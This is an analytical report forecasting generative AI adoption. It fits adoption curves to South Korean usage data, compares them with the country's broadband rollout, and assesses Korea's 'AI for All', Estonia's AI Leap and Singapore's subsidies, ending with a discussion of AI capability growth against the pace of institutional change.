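The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, based its forecast on four workplace technologies. Arnon, in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, started each technology's clock with its first mass-market product:

- the IBM PC in 1981 for personal computers
- the Netscape browser in 1995 for the internet
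- Amazon's S3 storage service in 2006 for cloud computing
- the iPhone in 2007 for smartphones.

He then combined the four curves into one, applied it to generative AI from 2022, and extended it to 35 years after launch.

All four technologies reached 40–50% of workers by the end of their first decade, and then growth slowed sharply. If generative AI followed them, it would reach that range around 2032. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of employed Americans already used it for their jobs. Arnon noticed that AI was somewhat ahead of the older technologies in 2024, and its lead has grown since.

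The four curves look surprisingly similar, given that they measure different things. For personal computers and the internet, surveys asked workers what they used. For cloud computing, Arnon counted everyone employed at a firm that used it, including people who never used it themselves. For smartphones, he counted an industry as an adopter once 2% of its job adverts mentioned them. A forecaster can't tell how much of the shared pattern comes from how people adopt technology and how much from these definitions.

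Arnon mainly forecasts absorption, which he expects to be much slower than use. He assumes that businesses will build generative AI almost fully into production within about fifteen years, wherever doing so is profitable. On that assumption, he estimates that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2025 and that its contribution would peak at about 0.2 points in the early 2030s. By 2035, productivity and GDP would be 1.5% higher than without AI.

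Workers' estimates suggest a faster effect. In early 2026 they said generative AI saved 2.2% of all work hours. If employers turned all of this time into extra output, and labour made up about 60% of costs, output would already be around 1.3% higher, close to what Arnon expects nine years later. Workers may overstate the time they save, or spend much of it on something other than extra work. The forecast may also be too low. It assumes labour savings of about 25%, based on studies of tools released between 2022 and 2025, rising to only 40% over the coming decades, and AI has improved a good deal since those studies.

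### The Bass model

Marketing researchers often use a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It has two parameters, usually written p and q, and called a and b below to avoid confusion with p(t), the share of people who have adopted. The first, a, is the chance that someone adopts in a given year for reasons that have nothing to do with other users, such as an advert. The second, b, measures how much that chance rises as other people adopt. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who already have the product, the chance that one of the others adopts in a given year is:

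a + b × F

Starting from zero at launch, this gives the fraction of eventual adopters after t years:

F(t) = (1 − exp(−(a + b)t)) / (1 + (b/a) × exp(−(a + b)t))

When *a* is close to zero, the Bass curve has the same shape as the logistic. The practical difference is that the Bass curve is tied to the launch date, while a forecaster can shift a logistic curve earlier or later to fit the data because it never starts from exactly zero.

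Typical values for consumer products are about 0.03 for a and 0.38 for b. With these values, a product reaches 20% of its eventual adopters after 3.6 years, the time from ChatGPT's launch to June 2026, and half after about 6.5 years. If 90% of people eventually used AI, 18% of all people would be using it by mid-2026. *S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption* (Nam, 2026) reports that actual adoption in the second quarter was 40.6% in South Korea and 18.8% worldwide.

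The match with the world figure is probably a coincidence. The typical values come mostly from products sold in rich countries, where AI has spread much faster than the world figure of 18%. In poorer countries, a third of people lack internet access and so can't use a chatbot, which pulls the world average down.

Before launch, a forecaster has to take both of the Bass model's parameters from similar products, so the model has the same problem as any reference class. After launch, the forecaster can estimate the parameters from the data, but by then part of the forecast period has passed.

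### How officials and companies did

People close to a rollout have information that a curve doesn't include, such as planned price cuts. In the original cases, their forecasts were good late in a rollout and poor early on. For comparison, the table also includes a purely mechanical forecast, a straight line fitted to Estonia's first eight elections with online voting.

| Forecast or target | Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
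|---|---|---|---|
| Korea Telecom: Korean broadband subscribers in 2003 | 2002 | 11.9 million | 11.2 million |
| Singapore's prime minister: broadband users by the end of 2001 | Early in the rollout | 400,000 | 950,000 or about 300,000, depending on the count |
| Estonia's information authority: digital signatures in a 2008 campaign | 2008 | 50,000 | 11,126 |
| British government: users of the Verify identity scheme by 2020 | 2016 | 25 million | About 5.4 million, as projected in 2019 |
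| Straight line: Estonian votes cast online in 2019 | Data to 2015 | 46% | 46.7% |
| Straight line: Estonian votes cast online in 2025 | Data to 2015 | 63% | 45.6% |

Korea Telecom's forecast was only 6% too high, but it was easy to make. Kelly and colleagues report that Korea already had some 10 million subscribers by June 2002. Assuming no further growth would have given a figure 1.2 million too low for the end of 2003, not much worse than Korea Telecom's, which was 0.7 million too high.

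It is hard to tell whether Singapore met its target because the higher count includes people who used broadband anywhere, not just at home. By the lower count, Singapore had just over 300,000 users in June 2001 and needed another 100,000 in six months to meet the target. A take-up target is of little use unless the government says in advance how it will count users.

The British and Estonian agencies overestimated demand for their own services by a factor of four to five. They had an incentive to be optimistic, since a high forecast helps to justify a budget. Both also assumed that people would want to use the services, but few organisations gave people a reason to.

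Experts can also underestimate adoption. Ministry officials and others told Aizu that nobody had predicted Korea's broadband boom. The executives surveyed in 2026 may be making a similar mistake about AI. They expected few more firms to adopt it, but workers' use keeps rising.

### Fitting a curve to South Korea's AI use

South Korea is the best test case because its AI use is growing quickly and its broadband record is detailed. Microsoft estimates that 25.9% of people aged 15 to 64 there used generative AI in the first half of 2025 and 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft dates the first figure to June 2025, and 조 (2026), in *MS "韓 생성형 AI 사용률 40% 첫 돌파…세계 12위로 상승"*, an article in a Korean technology newspaper, dates the second to June 2026, so on these dates the two figures are one year apart.

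On a logistic curve, the ratio of people who have adopted to eventual adopters who haven't, p/(K − p), grows by the same factor every year. That factor is e^r. Once the forecaster has picked a ceiling K, two observations are enough to find r. With a ceiling of 90%:

June 2025: 25.9 ÷ (90 − 25.9) = 0.404

June 2026: 40.6 ÷ (90 − 40.6) = 0.822

r = ln(0.822 ÷ 0.404) = 0.71 per year

When half of working-age people use AI, the ratio will be 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25. Three quarters corresponds to 75 ÷ 15 = 5. The time from June 2026 to each is:

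Half: ln(1.25 ÷ 0.822) ÷ 0.71 = 0.59 years

Three quarters: ln(5 ÷ 0.822) ÷ 0.71 = 2.54 years

South Korea would therefore reach 50% in about February 2027 and 75% in about January 2029. With a ceiling of 60%, the same steps give an r of 1.01, and South Korea would reach 50% in about May 2027 but would never reach 75%.

The dates are a little uncertain because Microsoft may average its data over each period. If it does, the two figures belong at the midpoints of their periods, which are thirteen and a half months apart. With a 90% ceiling, r then falls to 0.63 and the date for reaching three quarters moves to the spring of 2029. The dates for reaching half change by less than a month.

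The figures not used in the fit give a rough test of both curves. For example, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that Korean AI use grew 81% from October 2024 to the second half of 2025, which implies a starting level of about 17%.

| Date | Microsoft's estimate | Curve with 90% ceiling | Curve with 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | About 17% | 18% | 17% |
| June 2025 | 25.9% | 25.9% (fitted) | 25.9% (fitted) |
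| December 2025 | 30.7% | 32.9% | 33.5% |
| March 2026 | 37.1% | 36.7% | 37.1% |
| June 2026 | 40.6% | 40.6% (fitted) | 40.6% (fitted) |
| December 2030 | | 86% | 60% |

Both curves fit the data well, including for October 2024, eight months before the first fitted point. Their largest error is nearly three points, in December 2025, just before Korean adoption sped up. But the data can't show which ceiling is right, because the curves stay within about a point of each other up to June 2026. Their forecasts for the end of 2030 are 26 points apart.

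The Bass model's forecast differs from the logistic curve's by a few months. With a 90% ceiling and ChatGPT's launch as the starting date, fitting the Bass model to the two Korean figures gives 0.066 for a and 0.53 for b, both well above the typical values. South Korea would reach 50% adoption in February 2027 and 75% in May 2029. The choice of ceiling matters more than the choice of model, because it determines whether adoption ever reaches 75%.

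### How AI compares with Korean broadband

AI matched the pace of Korean broadband for about two and a half years and then fell behind. Korea had about 14.6 million households in 2001, as implied by the cable industry's figures in Kelly and colleagues. Broadband subscriptions equalled 27% of that number at the end of 2000, two and a half years after the first commercial service. AI use was 26% two and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. A year later, broadband subscriptions had doubled to 54% of households, while AI had reached 41% of working-age people. Some subscriptions belonged to businesses, but too few to explain the gap.

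Korean households signed up for broadband faster than people have adopted chatbots. This is surprising, since the households had to order a line and pay about $30 a month for it, while a chatbot needs no installation and has a free version.

Broadband's growth slowed later, so AI catches up in the forecast. Korean subscriptions reached about three quarters of the number of households in early 2005, six and a half years after launch. The forecast with a 90% ceiling has AI reaching three quarters of working-age people a little over six years after ChatGPT's launch. This similarity lends some support to the higher curve, but only if AI growth doesn't slow early.

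We can also test the method by forecasting Korean broadband as if it were the end of 2001, using the figures for 2000 and 2001. A ceiling of 90% of households, or 13.1 million subscriptions, gives forecasts of 12.4 million for 2003 and 12.9 million for 2004. The actual figures were 11.2 and 11.9 million, so the forecast was about 10% too high in both years. A ceiling of 60% puts the plateau at 8.7 million, which Korea passed within a year. Actual subscriptions were between the two ceilings from 2002 to 2005 and later passed the higher one, reaching 94% of households by 2009.

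The AI forecast starts from a lower level, 41% against 54%, so its errors could well be larger.

### What the curves can't settle

Broadband figures are shares of homes, while AI figures are shares of people, and this difference is large enough to change which one is ahead. If 40.6% of adults use AI, between 41% and 65% of two-adult homes have at least one user, depending on how many of those homes have two. AI is behind Korean broadband at the same age if the share is 41%, but ahead of it if the share is 65%.

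The source of the data can matter even more than the unit. Applying the same method to Microsoft's US figures of 26.3% and 33.0%, with the same dates and a 90% ceiling, gives an r of 0.34 and a forecast that half of working-age Americans will be using AI by the autumn of 2028. The quarterly survey of American adults already put the share at 62% in mid-2026, more than two years earlier.

Ceilings are especially hard to estimate while a technology is still spreading. In 2025, Misra and colleagues compared AI use with income across countries and saw it levelling off at 25–40%, which they described as a potential ceiling under current conditions. Five economies were already above 40%. By early 2026 there were ten, and South Korea joined them a few months later. The lower curve for South Korea levels off at 60%, which looks too low because Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have already passed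 that level. However, Singapore's growth is slowing at 64%, and the ceiling there could be well short of 90%.

The product also keeps changing, and a fitted curve doesn't account for future changes. A logistic curve is based on growth that comes from users influencing non-users. But Microsoft attributes South Korea's growth in 2025 partly to better models and to a craze for AI-generated pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. On a benchmark built from the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. For many Koreans, chatbots therefore became useful years after ChatGPT's launch, much as the internet became useful to them only once it had Korean websites. If so, the growth rate of 0.71 partly reflects a one-time improvement in Korean-language ability, which can't be repeated now that the models score full marks. New abilities could also bring in people who see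 no use for today's chatbots, raising both the growth rate and the ceiling.

Improvements in AI also reach existing users without any new adoption. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through its API moves to the newest model within two months. Singapore's households needed a new cable to move from ADSL to fibre, and the change appeared in the statistics as a new rollout. When a chatbot improves, people can do more with it, but the number of users may not change.

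Finally, Microsoft's measure counts a light user the same as a programmer who runs agents all day. Every broadband subscriber paid a monthly bill, but only 20 million of ChatGPT's 500 million users, or 4%, paid for it in April 2025, down from about 5.5% in January 2024, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. People can get real value from a free service, but they can also easily stop using it. A forecast that three quarters of Koreans will use AI by 2029 is therefore a weaker claim than that three quarters of homes had broadband in 2005, and it leaves open how many people will depend on AI for anything important.

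## Are the same countries' AI programmes speeding up adoption?

There is little sign so far that these countries' AI programmes are speeding up adoption. Korea's AI use rose quickly before its free national service existed. Singapore already had some of the highest AI use in the world when its latest measures began, and Estonia's programme covers only secondary-school students and their teachers. Korea is the most useful case to follow because its service is meant for everyone and has a fixed start date, so researchers can compare use before and after.

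### Korea's "AI for All"

Korea's AI for All is the closest modern parallel to its broadband policy. The government plans to offer every resident a general chatbot, plus an agent that finds public services they qualify for and helps them apply. Koh (2026), *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year*, an article on the government's website, gives the aims as relying less on foreign AI and narrowing the digital divide. Foreign companies tightly limit free use, and Korea can't stop them from raising prices or withdrawing a service.

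The service had not launched by early December 2026, when the companies were still doing their final checks, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). The ministry had planned a test version for late September, but the closed test began on 16 October, according to 유 (2026), in *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입···전화·검색·카톡으로 승부수*.

Groups led by SK Telecom, KT (the former Korea Telecom) and the messaging company Kakao won the contract from a field of six (Nam (2026), *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Each is building AI into something people already use. SK Telecom's service works through phone calls and texts, Kakao's through the KakaoTalk messenger, and KT's partly through the television (김 (2026), *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시*). KakaoTalk's 49 million users won't have to install anything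 (박 (2026), *SKT '수요'·KT '이음'·카카오 '편리'…모두의 AI 개발 시동*). In a country of about 51 million people, coverage should be nearly complete on the first day.

The state is lending the three groups 512 Nvidia B200 chips in 2026 and will pay part of their running costs from 2027. In return, according to *Can AI be a public utility?* (Han, 2026), at least half of the operators' model usage must come from qualifying Korean models, and at least another 30% from models by other Korean companies. Foreign models are allowed only for jobs that Korean ones struggle with, such as difficult reasoning. An AI policy expert quoted by Han calls the programme essentially an industrial policy.

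Samsung and other Korean manufacturers also benefited from the country's broadband boom by selling the ADSL equipment. Subscribers could hardly tell who had made their modem, but people will notice if a chatbot gives worse answers than the one they used before.

#### Free, or paid for and refunded?

Two weeks before the launch, President Lee Jae Myung said he didn't want the service to be free. *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까* (최, 2026) reports his argument that people place little value on free things, and that users should pay even if they get the money back, perhaps in local currency. Lee also suggested giving people coupons to spend on the service they prefer, so that the companies would have to compete for them. *李대통령 "모두의 AI 무료 제공 반대"…데이터 배당 제안* (김, 2026) describes his idea of a "data dividend" for people whose use helps to improve Korean models. Three days later, VOV's *Hàn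 Quốc hướng đến phổ cập AI toàn dân* (2026) still described the service as free.

The coupons are the better idea because an operator with a fixed subsidy has little reason to attract users. Similarly, the company that built Singapore's fibre network earned money from each connected home whether or not the line worked well. Charging people and then refunding them is riskier because it adds a step before anyone can start. Only 42% of German cardholders set the PIN that their free digital identity requires, and a refund form could put people off in the same way.

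### Can Korea afford unlimited use?

Broadband was expensive to install, but an extra hour online cost Korea Telecom almost nothing. Every AI answer uses computing power, so an unlimited AI service costs more to provide the more people use it.

Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, estimates how many people the chips could serve. One B200 can produce about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) a second with a medium-sized model of 70 billion parameters. Nam assumes that each user asks four questions a day, that each answer takes 500 tokens, and that demand at the busiest time is six times the average. On those assumptions 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day, and all 512 could serve twice as many:

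512 × 10,000 tokens × 86,400 seconds ÷ 6 ÷ 2,000 tokens ≈ 37 million people

That is well above the government's estimate of 23 million Koreans using generative AI. But the result depends heavily on the model and how people use it. SK Telecom's main model has 688 billion parameters, almost ten times as many as the one in the calculation. If the chips' output fell in proportion, they could serve fewer than 4 million people a day. The real drop would probably be smaller, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

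Agents are the bigger problem. Someone whose agent uses 200,000 tokens a day consumes a hundred times as many as Nam's typical user. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the 512 chips would cost about $13 million a year, or less than 40 cents for each light user. Each heavy user would cost about $37 a year, and 23 million of them would cost about $840 million. The $3 is a round figure, but the hundredfold difference doesn't depend on it.

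Operators who can't charge or limit heavy users can still save money by giving everybody a smaller model. Nam sees this as the main dilemma, since smaller models may fail at complicated jobs such as applying for a benefit. The promise of unlimited use also attracts the people who cost the most to serve, including those who now pay for a foreign service. Officials require the basic functions to be free but let operators run advertising or charge for specialised features, according to *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스* (안, 2026).

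### Model quality and private rivals

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told the cabinet that the services had reached more than 90% of the performance of paid foreign ones. The original goal was to match the free foreign versions. Bae is in charge of the programme, and the percentage is hard to interpret without the tests behind it. A chatbot that is nearly as good on average can still be much worse at the task a user needs.

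Naver, which runs Korea's largest mobile platform, stayed out of the national programme, so the programme lacks one of the most obvious ways to reach Korean internet users. Naver has its own model and already offers free AI, and was reportedly worried that the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models would leave it with too little return.

The state-backed agents will also arrive after a popular private one. Pickle, an app by a Korean startup based in Silicon Valley, books restaurants, arranges transport and phones customer service lines. Nam (2026), in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*, reports that Pickle had more than 400,000 monthly users just over 40 days after its October launch, and was the most popular free app in Apple's Korean store. That is under 1% of the population, so it's too soon to call Pickle a mass service.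 But it gained these users without a national programme, and much of its appeal comes from making phone calls, which SK Telecom's agent will also do.

Some organisations have begun to restrict agents, citing worries about identity checks, personal data and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Korea's railway company has blocked Pickle from reserving tickets, and Pickle no longer works with KakaoTalk. An agent without access to the railway's booking system is in much the same position as a Japanese start-up without access to NTT's telephone exchanges.

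### Estonia's AI Leap and Singapore's subsidies

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, is named after the Tiger Leap school programme of the 1990s. President Alar Karis announced it in February 2025. The plan was to give AI tools to 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades and train 3,000 teachers from that September, then add 38,000 students, including those at vocational schools, a year later. The early budget for the first year was roughly €3 million, shared between the state and private donors.

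Even if all 58,000 students took part, they would be about 4% of Estonia's population. Many had probably already used a chatbot, since teenagers tend to be early users. The programme therefore can't raise national adoption much, and its main purpose is to teach students to use AI well. Researchers at the University of Tartu and Stanford are studying how it affects learning, but students can learn more from a supervised chatbot without the country adopting AI any faster.

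Researchers could also use the staggered start as a rough test of adoption, by comparing the students who got the tools in 2025 with those who had to wait until 2026. The two groups differ in age and type of school, so the researchers would have to measure how much each group used AI beforehand.

Singapore supports firms and workers more than households. In 2024 it promised more than S$1 billion over five years for AI computing, skills and industry. The 2026 budget offered six months of free access to premium AI tools to Singaporeans who take selected courses. It also let firms deduct four times their AI spending from taxable income, on up to S$50,000 a year. At the 17% corporate tax rate, a profitable firm that spends the full amount saves S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under the ordinary rules. A separate programme aims to help 10,000 firms and 100,000 workers over three years.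 Civil servants have their own chatbot, Pair.

Singapore's 2026 measures can't explain its lead, because Microsoft estimates that 58.6% of working-age people there were already using AI in the first half of 2025. Data on firms are a better place to look for an effect. IMDA, the agency that promotes the industry, found that the share of small and medium-sized firms using AI rose from 4.2% in 2023 to 14.5% in 2024. Singapore already subsidised digital tools for small firms in those years, but AI use was also growing in countries without such subsidies. To measure the effect, the government would have to compare firms that received a subsidy with similar firms that applied but didn't receive one.

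### What caused Korea's rise?

Microsoft attributes the rapid growth in Korean AI use in 2025 to government policy, models that had become much better at Korean, and the craze for turning photos into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. Policy is the least convincing of the three. AI for All can't have added users directly, because nobody could use the service in the period that Microsoft's figures cover. The idea was public well before the ministry announced its plans on 13 July 2026, though, since it was one of President Lee's main campaign pledges, as 최 notes. Other programmes also came too late. *배경훈 "국민 누구나 AI 잘 활용하도록"…모두의 AI 성장사다리 출범* (한, 2026) describes a national AI training scheme that began in August 2026, and *이재명 정부 2년차, “손에 잡히는 성과” 속도전* (안, 2026) reports that 47 central agencies were due to get an AI work system by the end of the year.

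Lee's pledge and other official enthusiasm may still have encouraged people, schools and employers to try AI earlier. But that effect is hard to detect, and governments are quick to claim credit for it, as Korean officials did after the broadband boom.

The picture craze fits the early part of the rise. ChatGPT's new image feature came out in March 2025 and gave people who had no use for a writing assistant a reason to open an account. The craze can't explain why growth was fastest in early 2026, almost a year later, unless many of those people stayed and found other uses. It was also worldwide, so it doesn't explain why adoption grew so much faster in Korea than in most countries.

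The models' better Korean is the most convincing of the three reasons, and Japan provides some support for it. By Microsoft's estimates, AI use grew by 57% in Korea and 48% in Japan between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% in the United States and 10% in Singapore. Japan had no free national chatbot either. New models presumably improved in Japanese as well as Korean, while English speakers had good models from the start. Similarly, few Koreans used the internet in the 1990s until it had content in Korean.

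The timing doesn't fit the language explanation perfectly. GPT-4o, which scored 75 on the Korean university entrance exam benchmark, came out in May 2024, but only about 17% of working-age Koreans used AI that October. People may have needed months to hear that chatbots had improved, especially if an early version had disappointed them. Two countries are also a small sample, and Japan started from a lower level, which makes fast percentage growth easier. Language probably explains more of the rise than the other two reasons, but the data don't show how much.

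### Which of the old conditions matter for AI?

A condition that was decisive for broadband or digital identity, such as a telephone line, may already be met for AI, so a government would gain little by providing it again. Nearly all Koreans can reach a chatbot through a phone or computer they already own, so AI for All adds much less coverage than Korea's 1990s network did. The scarce resource is computing power, which operators need more of as use grows. There is probably enough for everyone to ask a few questions a day, but not for everyone to keep an agent busy.

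Price has also become less important for getting started, because anyone can try a foreign chatbot for free. The limits on free versions mainly affect people who already use AI a lot, such as a student who runs out of messages halfway through an essay. Unlimited access should therefore increase usage among existing users more than it increases the number of users.

Competition between suppliers mattered most for broadband. Korea already has many competing chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Naver's services, and three state-backed ones are about to join them. But AI agents need permission from railways, banks, messaging apps and government offices, so a new company can't always reach customers without an established company's consent. The same problem was the main obstacle to broadband in Japan before 2000. Kakao controls Korea's main messaging app and runs one of the state-backed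 agents, so it has an obvious reason to keep competitors out.

Korea's government could address this by letting any agent that passes a security check connect to its planned public AI services, so that Pickle and others could compete with the chosen three. It plans to offer 46 of these services, 31 in 2026 and 15 in 2027, for jobs such as tax advice and issuing certificates, and people will be able to use them from apps they already have. Japan's access rules worked in a similar way, and they are the best available evidence for a policy that speeds up adoption. But a badly designed agent with access to tax records could do serious damage, so the security check would have to be strict.

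Defaults may matter more for AI than they did for broadband. A person who finds an assistant in KakaoTalk can try it within seconds, without first setting anything like the German PIN. Compulsion worked for Estonia's banks, which limited what customers could do with the old password cards, but the Korean plans contain nothing like that. Making AI the only way to reach a public service would shut out people who can't or won't use it, though phone and television versions might help some of them.

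People who don't use AI yet probably lack a good reason to start. Office workers and students already have one, but a pensioner may not. An agent that applies for benefits doesn't provide a daily reason, because people need most public services only a few times a year. Estonians filed taxes online for years without getting into the habit of using their ID cards. Using AI for phone calls looks more promising, since almost everybody dislikes waiting on hold, and people can want that problem solved without learning a new app.

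Training may help the same people, but the record doesn't suggest it will speed up adoption overall. Korea trained millions of adults in 2000–02, after its broadband boom had begun. President Lee has proposed giving points to people who study with the new service, which would reward many who would have used AI anyway.

Political continuity matters more for AI than for broadband because of AI's running costs. Once Korea had built its broadband network, a new government couldn't undo it by cutting a budget, but it could stop paying for AI chips. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the programme runs through 2030, the year President Lee's term ends. The president's policy chief says the state will carry the early risk and withdraw once the market can support itself, according to *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”* (최, 2026). Heavy users,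 who cost money every day, may not be profitable by 2030.

AI also raises a question of trust that was less pressing for early broadband. *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026) names privacy and safety as the decisive issues for the new services. Officials say the operators will store users' data and be responsible for leaks. Koreans have reason to be cautious after companies lost tens of millions of resident registration numbers. A data dividend would encourage them to share more.

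### What would count as success?

Deciding this before the launch matters because almost any result could look like a success afterwards. Officials say they will judge the services by user numbers and may replace an operator with very few users. But user numbers are nearly useless for judging whether the programme sped up adoption. SK Telecom's existing AI app has more than 10 million monthly users, and the company plans to relaunch it under the new brand. The national service could therefore report 10 million users in its first month even if all of them already used AI.

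A better test compares AI use with what would probably have happened anyway. The two curves fitted to Microsoft's Korean figures, with ceilings of 60% and 90%, put AI use at 54% and 63% of working-age people in December 2027, a year after the launch. Use clearly above 63% would be evidence that something had changed, while use between 54% and 63% would suggest that free access made little difference.

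A rise of five percentage points beyond the trend would be about 1.8 million of the roughly 36 million people aged 15 to 64. If AI for All had 10 million users, nearly one in five would have to be people who otherwise wouldn't be using AI. The thresholds below are judgements based on that arithmetic.

| What to measure by December 2027 | For state action | Against state action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people using any AI | 68% or more | 63% or less |
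| AI for All users who had never used AI before | One in five or more | Fewer than one in twenty |
| AI use in Japan | Stays on its earlier trend | Speeds up as much as Korea's |
| AI use among people over 60 | Catches up with younger people faster than before | Gap closes no faster than before |
| Applications for public services made through agents | Large and growing share | People chat with the agent but apply the old way |

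The comparison with Japan helps avoid crediting the government for growth that came from a better model. If a new version of ChatGPT brings in millions of Koreans in 2027, it should bring in Japanese users too. The last row covers absorption, which could go well even if the first row doesn't. Haggard (2026) argues in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* that a government can provide access simply by deciding to, but the benefits depend on how AI affects people's work and the decisions made about them. Haggard adds that Korea has not yet built the capacity to evaluate those effects.

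Microsoft's figures may not be suitable for the first row, because they cover few Korean services and leave out AI built into other software. If people switched from ChatGPT to the assistant in KakaoTalk, Microsoft could record a fall in AI use while total use was rising. Korea would do better to survey a random sample of the population before 15 December, ask how often people use any AI, and repeat the question a year later. The trend for the first row would then have to come from earlier surveys that asked the same question.

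Even a clear rise wouldn't show which part of the programme worked, because the free access, the availability in KakaoTalk and the government's publicity all start together. The public services allow a better comparison because their AI versions launch in two waves. If online applications rise for the 31 services that get an AI version in 2026 but not for the 15 that get one later, the AI version is probably the reason, unless the government started with the easiest services.

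## Could society absorb AI fast enough if capabilities took off?

Society probably could not absorb AI fast enough everywhere. AI capabilities already improve many times over in the time that the fastest past rollouts took to reach half a population, and institutions changed more slowly than households did. How much this matters depends on whether institutions would have to adapt before advanced AI could take effect, which is the main disagreement between people who expect a takeoff and people who don't.

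### How fast capabilities are improving

The most detailed recent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models now improve on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

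The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improve two to three times faster than other models.

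OpenAI's evidence comes from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's scores and proposes perplexity as a common measure for developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14%.

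That sevenfold jump probably overstates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. On the forum LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, which would make the jump partly a one-off. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart, because most of the gains between them came from later stages of training. Broader capability indexes don't show a matching break either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

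Models are also weaker where nobody can check the answer automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the work of changing an institution is also hard to check automatically.

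### How many model generations pass during a rollout?

METR times tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and measures a model's capability as the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. This length has doubled roughly every four months. The newsletter Understanding AI reports task lengths of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The calculation below counts each doubling as one model generation.

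New models come out more often than that. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, nine models set a record between 31 March 2025 and 5 March 2026, or about one every six weeks, though two of them beat the previous record by less than half a point.

Korean broadband went from 10% to 50% of households in about 18 months, between the middle of 2000 and late 2001. At the current pace of AI progress, that is time for:

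18 months ÷ 4 months = 4.5 generations

2^4.5 ≈ 23

If a model could do 12-hour tasks at the start, its successor at the end would be able to do 270-hour tasks, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The table shows the same calculation for other changes. Its last column shows the results if task length starts growing twice as fast, in line with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

| Change | Time taken | Record-setting models | Generations | Generations at double speed |
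|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean broadband, 10% to 50% of homes | 1.5 years | 13 | 4.5 | 9 |
| AI use among Americans, 10% to 50% | About 2 years | 17 | 6 | 12 |
| Organisations, 10% to 50% of the ceiling, with r at 0.85 a year | 2.6 years | 22 | 8 | 16 |
| Estonian officials accepting digital signatures | About 3 years | 26 | 9 | 18 |
| Singapore broadband, 10% to 50% of homes | About 4.5 years | 39 | 13.5 | 27 |
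| Estonian cardholders using the chip, 10% to 50% | About 5 years | 43 | 15 | 30 |

Estonia's digital signatures are the clearest example of an institution changing its procedures. It took three years to get from the signature law to the court ruling that enforced it. Over nine generations, AI would go from doing tasks that take a person 12 hours to doing tasks that take a person about three years.

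The longer rows are unrealistic as forecasts. Over Singapore's 4.5 years, the trend would reach tasks that take a person 70 working years, and the measure probably means little at that length. A 50% success rate is also much too low for an office that pays benefits, so a model's task length overstates what an institution could safely hand to it.

A rule can outlast many model generations. An agency can keep requiring a named official to approve every payment above a certain sum, however capable the models become. But a bank's practice of identifying customers by voice fails once models can imitate voices. The number of generations therefore matters most for procedures that depend on something AI can't yet do.

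### Why better models might not spread faster

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will spread gradually. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they expect people and institutions to shape its effects, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies, and expect us to remain in control of it.

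They divide the process into four stages. Narayanan illustrates these with programming in slides for the World Bank. Researchers develop a capability, such as large language models. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals then start using it, perhaps to make simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt, and software could become highly personalised. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and speeding up the first does little to shorten the last.

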